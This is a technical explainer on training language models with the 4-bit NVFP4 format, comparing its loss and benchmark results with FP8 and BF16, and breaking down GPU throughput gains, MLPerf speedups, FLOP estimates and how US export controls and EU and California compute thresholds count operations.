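NVIDIA trained the 12B model on 10 trillion tokens in NVFP4 and compared it with an FP8 version. On MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, NVFP4 scored 62.58 and FP8 scored 62.62. The abstract reports this comparison, which is the second-closest match among the 14 tests. On the other tests, the scores differ by up to 3.7 points in either direction. NVFP4 did better on the grade-school mathematics test GSM8K (92.27 against 89.08) and worse on both coding tests (an average of 56.67 against 59.52).

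The loss gap stayed below 1% for most of training, then widened to slightly above 1.5% as the learning rate, which sets the size of each update, came down at the end. On the 8B model, closing a gap of one percentage point took 36% more tokens. At that rate, closing a 1.5% gap would take nearly 60% more, which could cancel much of the benefit of faster arithmetic. NVIDIA instead cut the gap to 0.5% by running only the forward pass in BF16 for the last 18% of training, about 6% of the total computation. Switching both passes to BF16 closed the gap.

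NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) describes a much larger run with the same basic recipe. The model is a mixture of experts, so it sends each token through only a few of its many subnetworks and uses 55 billion of its 550 billion parameters at a time. NVIDIA trained it on 20 trillion tokens and says it knows of no larger demonstration of stable NVFP4 training.

NVIDIA had no full BF16 run to compare with the 4-bit model. Instead, it copied the model after 5, 10 and 16 trillion tokens, switched each copy to BF16 and trained it for another 74 billion tokens. The average gap between the copies and the 4-bit run was below 0.4%. This probably understates the difference from a model trained in BF16 throughout, because the copies started with weights from 4-bit training and their BF16 training covered less than 0.4% as many tokens as the full run. The gap was still growing in the first two copies,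 from 0.27% to 0.33% and from 0.28% to 0.34%.

Only the 16-trillion-token copy falls in the period when the learning rate was decreasing, which is when the 12B model's gap had widened. The gap between this copy and the main run shrank to 0.03%, but both were heading into the same training divergence, during which the gap moved toward zero. Switching to BF16 did not stop the divergence. This suggests that 4-bit arithmetic was not sustaining it, but doesn't rule out earlier damage to the weights.

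*What Matters for NVFP4 Training?* (Agrusa, Panferov et al., 2026) provides a cleaner comparison, with full BF16 baselines for an 8B model and a 30B mixture of experts, each trained on up to a trillion tokens. Its improved recipe finished with gaps to BF16 of just under 1.2% and 0.81%, which were 0.24 and 0.36 percentage points smaller than with NVIDIA's 2025 recipe. The new recipe drops two-dimensional scaling, extends the Hadamard transforms and replaces stochastic rounding with a method that has smaller errors, leaving only the high-precision layers unchanged from the original four parts. With those layers also in 4 bits, the 8B model trained normally at first but diverged after more than 300 billion tokens.

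They also found that the ranking of recipes didn't settle until well past 150 billion tokens, and that weaker recipes often looked better early on. Short experiments can therefore reveal a recipe that fails badly, but they can't show which of several working recipes is best.

Agrusa and colleagues also repeated NVIDIA's 2025 recipe three times on each model, which helps to interpret the 12B scores. On the 8B model, MMLU-Pro varied by 9.8% of the top score between identical runs, so the 12B model's agreement to within 0.04 points is partly luck. Coding scores varied by about 6% on average, and the 12B model's coding deficit was 4.8%, so NVIDIA may be right that the deficit is noise. However, a larger model trained on ten times as much data could vary less. Final losses differed by less than 0.1% between runs, so the loss gap is much better evidence than the test scores.

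### Evidence from outside NVIDIA

NVIDIA staff wrote or co-wrote all three of those studies. Independent experiments mostly agree with them but are much smaller. In *Dissecting Outlier Dynamics in LLM NVFP4 Pretraining*, Dong, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.3B-parameter model on 60 billion tokens and reduced the gap to BF16 from 0.94% to 0.58%. They found that outliers jump between channels (fixed positions in the activations) early in training but later settle in a few, where software can correct the rounding error. Outliers also build up in the deepest layers, which fits NVIDIA's finding that the last layers need more precision. The size of the improvement is less certain, because 60 billion tokens is well short of where Agrusa and colleagues saw rankings settle.

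In *TetraJet-v2*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) put every linear layer in NVFP4, training models of up to 370 million parameters on up to 212 billion tokens. They attribute much of the remaining gap to BF16 to weight oscillation. If a scaled master weight is close to 0.25, halfway between 0 and 0.5, tiny updates can push it back and forth across that midpoint, and the 4-bit weight jumps by 0.5 each time. They detect weights whose rounded value moves far more than the master copy and reset the master copy to the rounded value. Together with better handling of outliers, this cut the gap by an average of 51.3% compared with earlier methods. Larger models may still need high-precision layers, since the 8B model of Agrusa and colleagues failed only after 300 billion tokens.

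A version of the same reset also helps MXFP4. In *Training an MoE LLM in MXFP4*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) at AMD, NVIDIA's competitor, trained a 20B mixture of experts to a loss of 3.3350, 0.2% above the 3.3283 reached in BF16. This gap is not directly comparable to NVIDIA's 2.5% for MXFP4, because the AMD run covered only about 2 billion tokens and simulated the 4-bit rounding on hardware that multiplied in higher precision. Several other techniques reduced the rounding error in individual operations without improving the trained model.

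Other leading labs have released 4-bit models without necessarily training them with 4-bit arithmetic. *Transforms for LLM Quantization* (2026) notes that OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b stores its expert weights in MXFP4 but does not convert attention, embeddings or the output layer. Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking stores its experts as 4-bit integers, after training that exposed the model to the rounding. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a similar step after pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from general text. The software rounds expert weights to FP4 and then converts them to FP8 for the multiplication, so the model adapts to 4-bit weights without 4-bit matrix products in those layers. OpenAI is rumoured to have trained gpt-oss-120b in FP4, but *Practical FP4 Training for Large-Scale MoE Models on Hopper GPUs* (2026) found no public documentation of how it was trained.

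Some groups have used NVFP4 in reinforcement learning, where a model generates answers and learns from their scores. LMSYS's *Towards Blackwell-Native 8-bit and 4-bit RL* (2026) reports that a 30B model earned nearly the same rewards in BF16 and in five lower-precision configurations. The NVFP4 recipe applied only to the expert layers.

The clearest case of another lab using 4-bit arithmetic in pretraining is Inkling 2 Small, which Thinking Machines Lab's *End‑to‑End 4‑Bit Training* described in November 2026. Thinking Machines says it knows of no larger model with a native 4-bit forward pass from the start of pretraining to the end of reinforcement learning. Only the expert layers use NVFP4, and the backward pass runs in MXFP8, an 8-bit block-scaled format. Thinking Machines chose the wider format for the backward pass because a consistent bias in gradients can build up from one training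 step to the next, whereas random errors average out over a batch.

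## Throughput gains per chip and how to compare FLOP figures

Tensor Cores run at a different speed in each format, so a training run that mixes 4-bit, 8-bit and 16-bit arithmetic has no single peak throughput to compare it with. This also complicates comparisons between chips, because NVIDIA tends to advertise each generation in its narrowest format, and the headline figures combine gains from better hardware with gains from narrower formats. The table below separates the two. All figures are dense, in TFLOP/s, except that the A100's INT4 figure counts integer operations.

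| GPU | Ordinary FP32 | 16-bit Tensor Core | Narrowest format | Dies | Maximum watts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V100 | 15.7 | 125 | 125 (FP16) | 1 | 300 |
| A100 | 19.5 | 312 | 1,248 (INT4) | 1 | 400 |
| H100 | 67 | 989 | 1,979 (FP8) | 1 | 700 |
| B200 | 80 | 2,500 | 10,000 (NVFP4) | 2 | 1,200 |
| Blackwell Ultra | 83 | 2,500 | 15,000 (NVFP4) | 2 | 1,400 |

The V100 figures come from an NVIDIA datasheet (2019). The B200 row describes the version in the GB200 superchip, for which NVIDIA gives figures per pair of GPUs. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, lists the standard B200 about a tenth lower, at roughly 2,200 TFLOP/s at 16-bit precision.

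### The 120-fold increase since the V100

At 16-bit precision, peak throughput per chip rose 20 times from the V100 to Blackwell Ultra. Comparing each chip's narrowest Tensor Core format gives an increase of 120 times, from 125 to 15,000 TFLOP/s, but the V100 figure is for 16-bit numbers and the Blackwell Ultra figure is for 4-bit ones. The additional factor of 6 is the difference between 16-bit and 4-bit throughput on Blackwell Ultra.

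Within the 20-fold part, a factor of 8 comes from larger Tensor Cores, which increase the FP16 arithmetic each SM does per cycle compared with the V100. The remaining factor of 2.5 comes from a faster clock and twice as many SMs, spread over two dies.

Tensor Core design accounts for only part of the factor of 8, because the larger units also needed more transistors. Tirumala and Wong (2024), in *NVIDIA Blackwell Platform*, report 21 billion transistors for the V100 and 208 billion for Blackwell, on dies of about the same size. Throughput rose 20 times with 10 times the transistors, so throughput per transistor doubled. Ordinary FP32 throughput grew only about 5 times over the same period, so NVIDIA put a disproportionate share of the new transistors into matrix arithmetic.

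Power rose too, from 300 to 1,400 watts. Per watt, the 16-bit gain is about 4.3 times and the headline gain about 26 times.

### NVIDIA's 7.5 times over Hopper

NVIDIA describes Blackwell Ultra's 15 petaFLOP/s (15,000 TFLOP/s) as a 7.5-fold increase over the H100 and H200, but it is comparing NVFP4 on the new chip with FP8 on the older chips. In FP8, throughput rises from 2 to 5 petaFLOP/s, a 2.5-fold increase, and the 16-bit gain is nearly the same.

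That 2.5-times gain compares two dies with one, so the gain per die is 1.25 times. Each Blackwell SM does twice as much per cycle as a Hopper SM, but the gain per die is smaller because each Blackwell die has at most 80 SMs, against 132 active SMs on the H100. Maximum power doubled, so the gain per watt is also about 1.25 times. Blackwell has 2.6 times as many transistors as Hopper, so 16-bit throughput per transistor did not increase.

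The format accounts for the other factor of 3. On the B200, NVFP4 is twice as fast as FP8, as expected from halving the bits. Blackwell Ultra raises this to three times, but NVIDIA sacrificed throughput in other formats to achieve it. INT8 throughput fell to about a thirtieth of the B200's, and 64-bit throughput fell by a similar factor. The number of bits alone is therefore a poor guide to speed. On Blackwell Ultra, FP8 is 30 times faster than INT8, although both use 8 bits.

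### Two estimates of what Tensor Cores and formats contributed

Epoch AI estimates that Tensor Cores and new number formats account for about half of the improvement in performance since their introduction. It fitted a separate performance trend to each format, using accelerators from many companies, and measured the average gap between the trends. On average, TF32 was about 6 times faster than ordinary FP32, 16-bit Tensor Core arithmetic 11 times and INT8 13 times.

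The "half" figure holds on a logarithmic scale, where equal factors count as equal contributions, though Epoch AI doesn't explain how it follows from these ratios. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* (2023), FP32 performance doubled every 2.3 years. At that rate, it would increase about 15-fold over the nine years from 2016 to 2025. Multiplying by 13 for INT8 gives a total gain of roughly 200-fold, and the two factors contribute almost equally to it.

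For NVIDIA's flagship chips, the estimate of half is probably too low. It leaves out 4-bit formats and includes many chips that few labs use for training. It also assumes that the trends run roughly parallel, but the ratio of 16-bit Tensor Core throughput to ordinary FP32 throughput rose from 8 on the V100 to 15 on the H100 and 30 on Blackwell Ultra. Peak throughput increased by a factor of about 1,400 from the P100's 10.6 TFLOP/s in FP32 to Blackwell Ultra's 15,000 in NVFP4. Ordinary FP32 throughput increased by a factor of 8 over that period, which leaves a factor of 180 for Tensor Cores and formats, or a little over 70% of the total gain on a logarithmic scale.

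Dally gave a different split in his 2023 Hot Chips talk, starting from the K20X, a 2012 GPU with no special support for neural networks. *DL Efficiency Through Technology* (Dally, 2024) extended that split to the B200.

| Source of the gain | K20X to H100 | K20X to B200 |
|---|---|---|
| Number formats | 16× | 32× |
| Complex instructions | 12.5× | 12.5× |
| Manufacturing process | 2.5× | 3× |
| Sparsity | 2× | 2× |
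| Die size | – | 2× |
| Product | 1,000× | 4,800× |

"Complex instructions" covers the Tensor Core's matrix instructions and the older dot product instruction. Complex instructions and number formats together account for about 71% of the gain to the B200 on a logarithmic scale, close to the figure for the P100 and Blackwell Ultra.

Both of Dally's totals start from dense FP32 and end with sparse throughput in a narrow format. Most labs don't use sparsity, so the dense gains of about 500 and 2,500 times are more useful.

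The boundary between gains from formats and gains from instructions is also somewhat unclear. In a talk for the *NUS120 Distinguished Speaker Series* (2026), Dally argued that a multiplier's energy use grows with the square of the number of bits, so halving the bits saves about a factor of 4. Three halvings, from 32 bits to 4, would then give a gain of nearly 64 times, not 32. Published peak throughput usually only doubles with each halving, as on the A100 from FP16 to INT8 to INT4.

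The V100's ordinary cores reach 31 TFLOP/s in FP16, twice their FP32 speed, and its Tensor Cores reach 125 TFLOP/s. Of the Tensor Cores' eightfold advantage over FP32, a factor of 2 comes from the format and a factor of 4 from the matrix unit. Dally's accounting attributes more of the gain to formats, but it measures energy rather than peak throughput. Energy is also a valid basis for comparison, because it limits how many arithmetic units a chip can run.

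Dally now puts instruction overhead at about 11%, so even if bigger instructions removed it completely, they would save only around a tenth of the energy.

### Sparse figures

Epoch AI writes that the H100 is 59 times faster in INT8 than in FP32, but its table lists about 2,000 trillion INT8 operations per second and 67 TFLOP/s in FP32, a ratio of 30. The higher ratio uses the sparse INT8 figure, which NVIDIA's specification page lists as 3,958 trillion operations per second (3,958 / 67 = 59). Dally's slides list the same chip at 2 petaFLOP/s dense and 4 sparse in 8-bit formats. Epoch AI's 2023 report, which uses dense figures, also gives a ratio of 30.

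Comparing dense figures with sparse ones can also make a new generation look faster when it isn't. A table in Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia shares Blackwell Ultra's secrets* (2025) lists FP8 throughput as 4.5 petaFLOP/s for the B200, which is a dense figure, and 10 for Blackwell Ultra, which is a sparse one. NVIDIA lists 5 dense and 10 sparse for both chips, so FP8 throughput did not increase. The FP4 row in the same table uses dense figures for both chips and shows a real gain, from 10 to 15 petaFLOP/s.

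Halving a sparse figure usually gives the dense one, but Blackwell Ultra's NVFP4 throughput is an exception. Its sparse peak is 20 petaFLOP/s, the same as the B200's, while its dense peak is 15. Halving the sparse peak would give 10 and miss the chip's main improvement.

### From peak throughput to training time

Faster matrix arithmetic only shortens the part of a training step that consists of matrix arithmetic. Amdahl's law gives the effect on the whole. If a fraction p of the time runs s times faster, the overall speedup is

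1 / ((1 − p) + p / s)

Suppose a step takes 100 milliseconds, 70 of them spent on matrix multiplications, and a new format makes those multiplications four times faster. The step now takes 30 + 17.5 = 47.5 milliseconds, a speedup of 2.1 times. Even with infinitely fast Tensor Cores, the step would take 30 milliseconds, so the speedup could not exceed about 3.3 times.

The other 30 milliseconds might go to communication between GPUs, weight updates or the exponentials in attention, the operation that relates each token to the others. Hardware for these parts has improved more slowly than Tensor Cores. Between Hopper and Blackwell, FP8 throughput rose by a factor of 2.5, but the rate of computing exponentials rose only from 4.5 to 5 trillion per second. Blackwell Ultra raised it to 10.7 trillion. Main-memory bandwidth has grown by a factor of about 9 since the V100, from 0.9 to 8 TB/s.

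MLPerf Training, a benchmark suite from the industry consortium MLCommons, measures how long a system takes to train a given model to a set quality. In NVIDIA's first Blackwell submissions, in November 2024, each GPU was twice as fast as a Hopper GPU at pretraining GPT-3 and 2.2 times as fast at fine-tuning Llama 2 70B. Those submissions used no 4-bit arithmetic, so the relevant ratio of peak throughput is about 2.5, fairly close to the measured gains.

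Measured speedups fall further short of the peak ratio when the number format also changes. NVIDIA's *3 Ways NVFP4 Accelerates AI Training and Inference* reports that 512 Blackwell Ultra GPUs using NVFP4 completed the Llama 3.1 405B pretraining test in 64.6 minutes. This was 1.9 times as fast as 512 Blackwell GPUs using FP8 in the previous round, although the peak ratio is 3. By Amdahl's law, that would fit a run in which about 71% of the time sped up threefold. The fit is rough because the software and the speed of computing exponentials also changed. NVIDIA also reported a speedup of more than four times over Hopper on the same test with equal numbers of GPUs, a little over half of the advertised 7.5.

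Software can account for a large part of such gains. Dally showed the H100 running up to 6.7 times as fast as in NVIDIA's first A100 results, but better software had already made the A100 up to 2.5 times faster. If both figures come from the same test, the new chip contributed a factor of about 2.7.

The latest results, from November 2026, compare Rubin with Blackwell Ultra in the same round, which removes much of this problem. NVIDIA (2026) gives these gains per GPU:

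| Test | Rubin relative to Blackwell Ultra |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 671B | 2× |
| gpt-oss 20B | 1.6× |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.6× |
| Llama 2 70B fine-tuning | 1.5× |
| FLUX.1 image generation | 1.5× |
| Qwen3.5 397B reinforcement learning | 1.4× |
| DLRMv4 recommender | 1.4× |

In the DeepSeek-V3 test, 1,024 Rubin GPUs took 4.14 minutes and the same number of Blackwell Ultra GPUs took 8.03 minutes, a speedup of 1.94 times. NVIDIA rates Rubin at 35 petaFLOP/s for NVFP4 training, 2.3 times Blackwell Ultra's dense peak, so the speedup in every test was smaller than the ratio of peak rates. NVIDIA also quotes 50 petaFLOP/s for inference, and using that figure would raise the ratio to 3.3. NVIDIA tuned and submitted both sets of results, and an ordinary lab's code may gain less.

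### Estimating the FLOP in a training run

The total FLOP in a training run doesn't depend on the number format. A common estimate is 6 × parameters × tokens. Each parameter takes part in one multiply-add per token in the forward pass and two in the backward pass, or 6 FLOP in all. For a mixture of experts, only the active parameters count, so Nemotron 3 Ultra took about

6 × 55 billion × 20 trillion = 6.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP

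The FLOP count would be the same in BF16, because the calculation doesn't depend on the number format. It leaves out some arithmetic, such as comparing tokens with each other in attention.

Labs often don't publish parameter or token counts, so outsiders estimate training compute by multiplying the number of chips, the training time in seconds, the peak throughput per chip and the utilization. The result depends heavily on which number format's peak they use. Suppose 10,000 Blackwell Ultra GPUs run for 50 days, and an analyst assumes 30% utilization. The estimate is 3.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP with the 16-bit peak and six times as much, 1.9 × 10²⁶, with the 4-bit peak.

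A sixfold error is the worst case, calculated by changing the peak while keeping utilization the same. If matrix multiplications took 70% of the time in 16 bits and ran six times faster in 4 bits, the whole run would be only 2.4 times faster. Utilization would drop from 30% of the 16-bit peak to 12% of the 4-bit peak, and the true total would be 7.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. An analyst who correctly guessed the format but kept the old utilization would still overestimate the total by a factor of 2.5. Epoch AI's 2023 range for training utilization, 20% to 70% of peak, may not apply here because it predates 4-bit training.

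### What legal thresholds count

California's SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ integer or floating-point operations, including those used in later fine-tuning. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations. Under both laws, an operation counts the same regardless of how many bits it uses. Nemotron 3 Ultra's pretraining is below both thresholds, at about 7% of California's and two-thirds of the EU's.

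The developer can count a run's operations directly, so the format creates no ambiguity for them. An outsider has to estimate the total, and the format they assume can determine whether the estimate exceeds a legal threshold. In the 10,000-GPU example, the true total is under California's threshold, but the estimate from the 4-bit peak is nearly double the threshold. Faster formats also make a fixed threshold cheaper to reach, because the same chips perform more operations per day.

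US export controls, which apply to chips rather than training runs, take bit length into account. The Commerce Department scores a chip by its total processing performance, which is its dense peak in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the operation. A chip that supports several formats gets the highest of their scores. The main control covers chips that score 4,800 or more, with lower limits for chips that have high performance relative to their die area. In January 2026 the department allowed case-by-case review of some exports to China for chips that score below 21,000 and have limited memory bandwidth.

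| GPU | Score in 16 bits | Score in 8 bits | Score in 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 4,992 | 4,992 |
| H100 | 15,824 | 15,832 | – |
| B200 | 40,000 | 40,000 | 40,000 |
| Blackwell Ultra | 40,000 | 40,000 | 60,000 |

Multiplying a chip's throughput by bit length gives the same result for every format as long as halving the bits doubles the speed. This is true of the A100, H100 and B200, but on Blackwell Ultra 4-bit arithmetic is six times as fast as 16-bit, rather than four times. Blackwell Ultra's official score is therefore 50% higher than the B200's, although the two chips have the same peak throughput in 16-bit and FP8 arithmetic.
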